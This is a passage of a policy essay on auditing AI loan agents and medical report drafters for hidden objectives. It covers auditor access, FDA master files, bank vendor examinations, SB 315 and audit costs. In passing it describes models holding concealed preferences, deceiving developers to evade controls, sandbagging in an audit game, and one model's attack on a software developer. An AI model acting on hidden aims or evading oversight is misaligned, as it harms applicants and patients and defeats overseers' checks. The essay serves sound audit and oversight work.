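| Prefilled replies, and permission to fine-tune a test copy | The language model's supplier | Aims that the agent does not reveal in ordinary conversation |
| Weights, internal activity, earlier versions and original training data | The language model's supplier | The cause of a preference, and whether it predates the vendor's work |

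A bank can get what the first row lists, and perhaps the second, by negotiating a contract. The supplier has good reasons to refuse what the last row lists, since the weights are its most valuable property and anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards.

The auditor can examine the weights without taking them away. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a developer must show its auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for an annual audit, but may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law covers a different kind of audit from the one a bank needs, but the same arrangement would suit an auditor who wanted to train a probe on the loan agent.

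A weaker alternative is for the supplier to run the tests and send the auditor the results. The auditor should then choose the test files at the last moment, so that nobody can tune the model to them. The auditor would still have to trust the supplier to report honestly.

Even an auditor with full access needs to know that the model being tested is the one in the product. A supplier might accidentally provide last month's version, or deliberately provide a copy without the hidden objective. The supplier could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does, and log it with each reply it sends the bank. An outsider would have to trust the log, because the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues means that comparing answers from the two copies won't prove that they are the same model.

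A vendor could avoid part of the problem by building its agent on a model whose weights anyone can download. If the vendor also shared its fine-tuned weights, the bank's auditor could examine the agent's internal activity and compare the agent with the original model. The auditor would usually still lack the original model's training data. In Anthropic's auditing game, the only team that failed had no access to the training data.

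Small banks have the least power to demand any of this. *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization*, an August 2026 proposal for a body that would set standards for bank vendors and certify them, notes that community banks have limited staff, expertise and negotiating leverage. Under the proposal, banks could use a shared independent assessment and spend their own effort on the risks particular to them. A vendor that would ignore one small bank's request for an audit might agree to it to win a certificate that hundreds of banks recognise.

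### Who should do the audit

| Auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The bank or device maker | Knows the setting and who might profit | Seldom has the access or the specialist skills |
| The foundation model's developer | Has the weights, the training data and the most experience | Judges its own product, and does not see the loan files or the hospital |
| An outside auditor | Can combine independence with deep access | Depends on whoever pays and on what the developer agrees to show |
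| The regulator | Can compel answers and compare many companies | Has few specialists and many other duties |

No single auditor in the table could fully audit the loan agent. The developer is best placed to look for aims the language model acquired before it was sold. The vendor can compare the model before and after fine-tuning. The bank can test whether the finished agent favours anyone, because it knows the brokers and holds the files. An outside auditor is most valuable for white-box work on the finished agent, because the bank can't do that work and the vendor shouldn't certify its own product.

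A bank has some reason to look hard for a hidden objective, because it suffers if the agent favours a broker. The maker of the X-ray device may have less reason to look, because it might have planted the rule or might lose years of work if an audit found one. For a high-risk device, the FDA would therefore learn more from an auditor the maker doesn't employ.

An outside auditor may still lack independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a firm's objectivity is doubtful if it helped design the controls it is assessing. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to submit to independent quality review. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from wider demand for it, but the advice is sound. An outside auditor also needs permission to publish unwelcome findings. A bank could write that into the contract, along with a rule that the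 vendor may correct factual errors in the report but not change its conclusions.

Regulators could check the auditors' work instead of auditing every product themselves, perhaps by testing the auditors on models with planted objectives. They could also step in when a supplier refuses access. Two existing legal routes would help them do both.

### FDA device master files

A device master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information without disclosing it to the device maker. According to the FDA's *Device Master Files*, the agency set up the system because manufacturers often use another company's parts or processes, and that company may not want to share its secrets with the manufacturer.

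For a device that drafts radiology reports, the language model's supplier could file its audit results with the FDA, along with a description of its training data and the limits of its tests. The supplier would then give the device maker a letter authorising the FDA to refer to the file. The maker would include the letter in its submission, and the FDA's reviewer would read the file alongside the submission. Other makers that use the same model could rely on the same file.

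Several existing rules suit this purpose. The FDA may inspect the file holder's facilities as part of its evaluation. Once the FDA has referred to the file and approved the maker's application, the supplier cannot withdraw its authorisation. The FDA also considers it necessary for the holder to notify clients before changing its product or operations, which would help with hosted models that change without notice.

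An audit report probably qualifies, though this is less certain. The FDA's listed types of master file include laboratory and other nonclinical study data, but none mentions software. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) covers a process, methodology or component used to make a device, and a foundation model is arguably a component. The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 suggests voluntary master files for such models, so the agency seems to think the system can accommodate them.

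There are two larger problems. First, filing is voluntary and the FDA doesn't specify what a file must contain, so a supplier could submit one full of benchmark scores. Second, the maker can't read the file, so it can't use the audit to improve its own tests. For example, the maker would want to know if the supplier had found that the model writes more cautiously about patients who pay for their own care. The supplier could give the maker a short summary that describes the behaviour without revealing the training details.

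### Examining vendors under the Bank Service Company Act

Bank regulators have a stronger power that they could use without the supplier's agreement. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962, as printed in the U.S. Code (2010), makes work that another company does for a bank subject to examination "to the same extent as if such services were being performed" by the bank on its own premises. An examiner could therefore ask the loan agent's vendor for its logs, fine-tuning data and the rewards it used in training.

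Regulators already use this power. Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) notes that the OCC and other regulators examine banks' significant service providers. In June 2026 The Daily Record (2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending. They were also asking about vendors, subcontractors and whether the bank could shut a system down quickly. If examiners are asking about subcontractors, they could easily also ask who audited the language model.

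However, the Act covers services performed for a bank, so it applies more clearly to a vendor that runs the loan agent on its own computers than to one that sells software for the bank to run. The language model's supplier might argue that it serves the vendor rather than the bank. The phrase "to the same extent" also limits what examiners can expect of a vendor. No rule requires a bank to audit an agent for hidden objectives, so an examiner would have little basis for faulting a vendor that had not done so.

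Examiners' findings may not reach everyone who needs them either. Covington reports that the OCC has asked whether it should share parts of its reports on service providers with more banks. Wider sharing would matter a good deal because a preference found in one bank's copy of the loan agent is probably in the other copies too. The Consumer Bankers Association (2026), a trade group, has encouraged regulators to use the Act to deal with service providers directly, but as a longer-term idea.

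### How far to rely on audits of the developer

Banks and device makers would save a lot of work if they could rely on an audit that the foundation model's developer had already commissioned. Two recent US measures will produce such audits, but neither was designed to detect whether a model favors a particular broker or insurer.

SB 315 is the first US law to require annual third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor to check that they comply with the law's section on safety frameworks, which are developers' published accounts of how they handle catastrophic risks. The auditor must describe any material departures from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls, but the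 law doesn't require the auditor to test a model's objectives.

It also covers far larger risks than those a bank worries about. The Illinois General Assembly defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If each bad loan to the broker's clients cost $10,000, more than 100,000 loans would have to go bad at once to exceed $1 billion. A model that delayed care for one insurer's patients might eventually harm more than 50 people, but over many months and at many hospitals. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

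The law's incident-reporting rules come closer to covering hidden objectives. Developers must tell the state within 72 hours if a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not apply to deception during a test designed to provoke it. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so a bank would normally learn of them only through the anonymised annual summary that the state will publish from 2029.

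A bank can use the audit report, which the developer must publish with redactions. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. A bank could read the report to see whether anyone had examined the model's behaviour or only the paperwork. Latham & Watkins expect few qualified auditors at first, because traditional auditors may know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may have little experience of formal audits.

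The White House accord of 29 September 2026 addresses alignment more directly but creates no legal duties, although President Trump called it morally binding. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. They should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and give oversight to an independent board committee.

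The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what independence means, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits.

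The audit's scope is also uncertain. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, the companies will announce how they plan to monitor alignment "around critical areas" and stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Those areas are unlikely to include whether a loan agent favours a mortgage broker. If the auditors publish their methods, a bank could treat a good report as a reason to trust the developer's honesty and general competence, but the report would be weak evidence about the loan agent.

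### Why an audit of the base model does not cover the product

Even an excellent audit of a developer's language model doesn't cover changes that a vendor makes later. For instance, training the model with a reward for quick closings could create a preference that wasn't there during the audit. SB 315 wouldn't fill this gap, because it doesn't require vendors with less than $500 million in revenue to commission an audit.

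Suppose that 2% of loan agents have a hidden objective, that half of these objectives come from the base model and half from the vendor's fine-tuning, and that an audit of the base model catches 60% of those from the base model. If the audit has a false-alarm rate of 5%, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 2% to about 1.4%. Fine-tuning accounts for about 70% of the remaining risk, and repeating the audit on the base model cannot reduce that share of the risk.

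A new setting can matter even if the model's weights stay the same. The developer's auditor probably never showed the model a broker's cover note, so a tendency to trust polished, confident paperwork would have looked harmless. In a bank, the same tendency could favour whichever broker writes the best notes. The model may also have new tools, such as the employment database, that give it new ways to help.

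For ordinary models, the Federal Reserve already regards it as sound practice to evaluate the adjustments made when a vendor's model is customised for a bank, and to consider further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. Fine-tuning is a form of customisation, and turning a general language model into a loan agent is a new use.

The base-model audit is still useful because it narrows the search. If the developer has looked carefully for aims that affect the model's general behaviour, the vendor can concentrate on what changed during fine-tuning, and the bank can concentrate on its own brokers.

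### How much auditing each type of system needs

A bank or device maker can't give every product a full audit. A reasonable rule would base the minimum audit on what the system can do, and require more if a hidden preference could seriously harm anyone, including people who aren't customers.

| System | Minimum before use | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier, such as the credit score or the X-ray triage device | Remove inputs it does not need, swap the values of those that remain, and compare results for every group that could profit | Repeat the swaps |
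| Language model that advises, such as one that drafts radiology reports | The same comparisons, repeated enough times to allow for varying answers, plus prefilled replies and a comparison with the base model | Repeat the comparisons, and the full audit if the base model or training method changed |
| Agent that acts, such as the loan agent | All of that, plus an outside audit with white-box access, tight permissions and monitoring of its actions | Repeat the comparisons before release and keep the old version ready |

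The loan agent belongs in the last row even though it can't approve a loan, because its searches and questions shape the file before a person sees it. The device that drafts reports is an adviser, because a radiologist can check the draft against the scan. If the manufacturer later let it order follow-up scans on its own, it would move down a row.

A classifier that reads images or free text may need more than the minimum audit, because swapping fields won't reveal what it infers from the images or text. The auditor could add a probe for the insurer or broker and have someone check a sample of the training labels.

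If a supplier refuses white-box access to an agent, the bank should treat the audit as incomplete and limit what the agent does. The bank could follow SR 26-2, in which the Federal Reserve suggests controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring when a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is finished. For the loan agent, staff could handle all the borderline applications, where favouritism would make the most difference, and leave the clear ones to the agent.

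### Cost and proportionality

The first objection is that audits cost too much for the risk involved. For a single bank, this looks right under some invented figures. Suppose a full audit costs $300,000 and catches 60% of hidden preferences, and the bank's system has a 2% chance of having one, which would cost the bank $5 million. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.6 × $5 million, or $60,000. Investigating false alarms at $100,000 each would reduce that by about $5,000, so the bank would pay $300,000 to save about $55,000.

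If 50 banks use the same agent and share one audit, each pays only $6,000 for the same expected saving. Every bank would still have to run its own tests on its own brokers, but those need only ordinary files and some computing time. Sharing the cost is the attraction of the shared assessments in the August proposal and of a master file that serves many device makers. Desai warns that an expensive process could also shut out smaller developers, and wants the requirements to match the risk.

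These figures count only the bank's losses, not the harm to applicants who lost a loan to one of the broker's clients. For a medical device, the corresponding harm would be delayed treatment. A bank that considers only its own costs will therefore audit less than the public would want, so regulators have a reason to ask for some audits that banks wouldn't choose to buy.

### Immature methods

Another objection is that alignment audits aren't good enough to write into regulations. The sandbagging game supports this, because the auditors did worse than chance. If the FDA refused to clear any device that failed an audit, it would probably block some good products and pass some bad ones.

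That is a good reason not to set a pass mark yet, but regulators can still include audits, because some methods are much more mature than others. Any competent tester can swap a broker's code or an insurer's name and interpret the result, while reading a model's internal activity is still research. A regulator could ask for the first kind of test now and invite companies to report the second without penalty, to build a record of what works. Bank regulators could use the request for information that the agencies promised in OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) to ask what vendors already do.

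Waiting has a cost as well. Banks are buying agents now, and contracts signed without a right to audit may run for years.

### False assurance

A clean audit might make people less careful. Desai raises a version of this worry, that customers could mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. A loan officer who has heard that the agent "passed its alignment audit" may well read its recommendations less closely, and a bank's board would probably be glad to stop asking questions about the agent.

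Auditors would reduce the danger by reporting exactly what they tested. A reader may take "No hidden objectives found" to mean that there are none. The auditor could instead write, "In 50,000 runs on borderline files, 1,000 for each of 50 brokers, no broker's approval rate was more than five points above the average." A reader could then see that the test covered approvals for 50 brokers, but not the questions the agent asked or the bank's own sales staff. The auditor should also report how often the same method caught planted preferences.

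The report should also expire. The accounting body AICPA and its partner AIUC have announced a service that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly tests can miss problems that arise between them, but an expiry date makes it harder to mistake the report's findings for permanent facts about the product.

A clean audit would still give some false assurance, since busy people don't read scope statements. A bank therefore shouldn't relax any other control on the basis of that audit alone.

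### Limiting permissions instead of looking for motives

Some security engineers would say that a bank doesn't need to know an agent's objectives if the agent can't do any damage, and that money for an alignment audit would be better spent on restricting the agent's permissions and requiring a person to approve its actions. These controls work against errors, intruders and hidden objectives, even if nobody knows which is present. For example, a test environment without internet access would have prevented Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software developer, whatever the model's reasons.

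The engineers are right about large and visible harms, and a bank that can afford only one control should usually limit the agent's permissions. Shutting down the agent is also a useful last resort, but somebody has to notice a problem first.

The argument is much weaker for harm that an agent can do within its permissions. For example, the loan officer would rarely catch the broker preference. The bank could run a real check by having staff rework a random sample of applications from the original documents without seeing the agent's version. But that is already a search for a preference, and it takes staff time on every file they rework.

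Each permission the bank removes also leaves less for an auditor to examine. If the bank made the agent ask every applicant the same questions and hid the broker's name from it, the auditor could skip the interviews about gaps in employment and focus on how the agent words its summaries.
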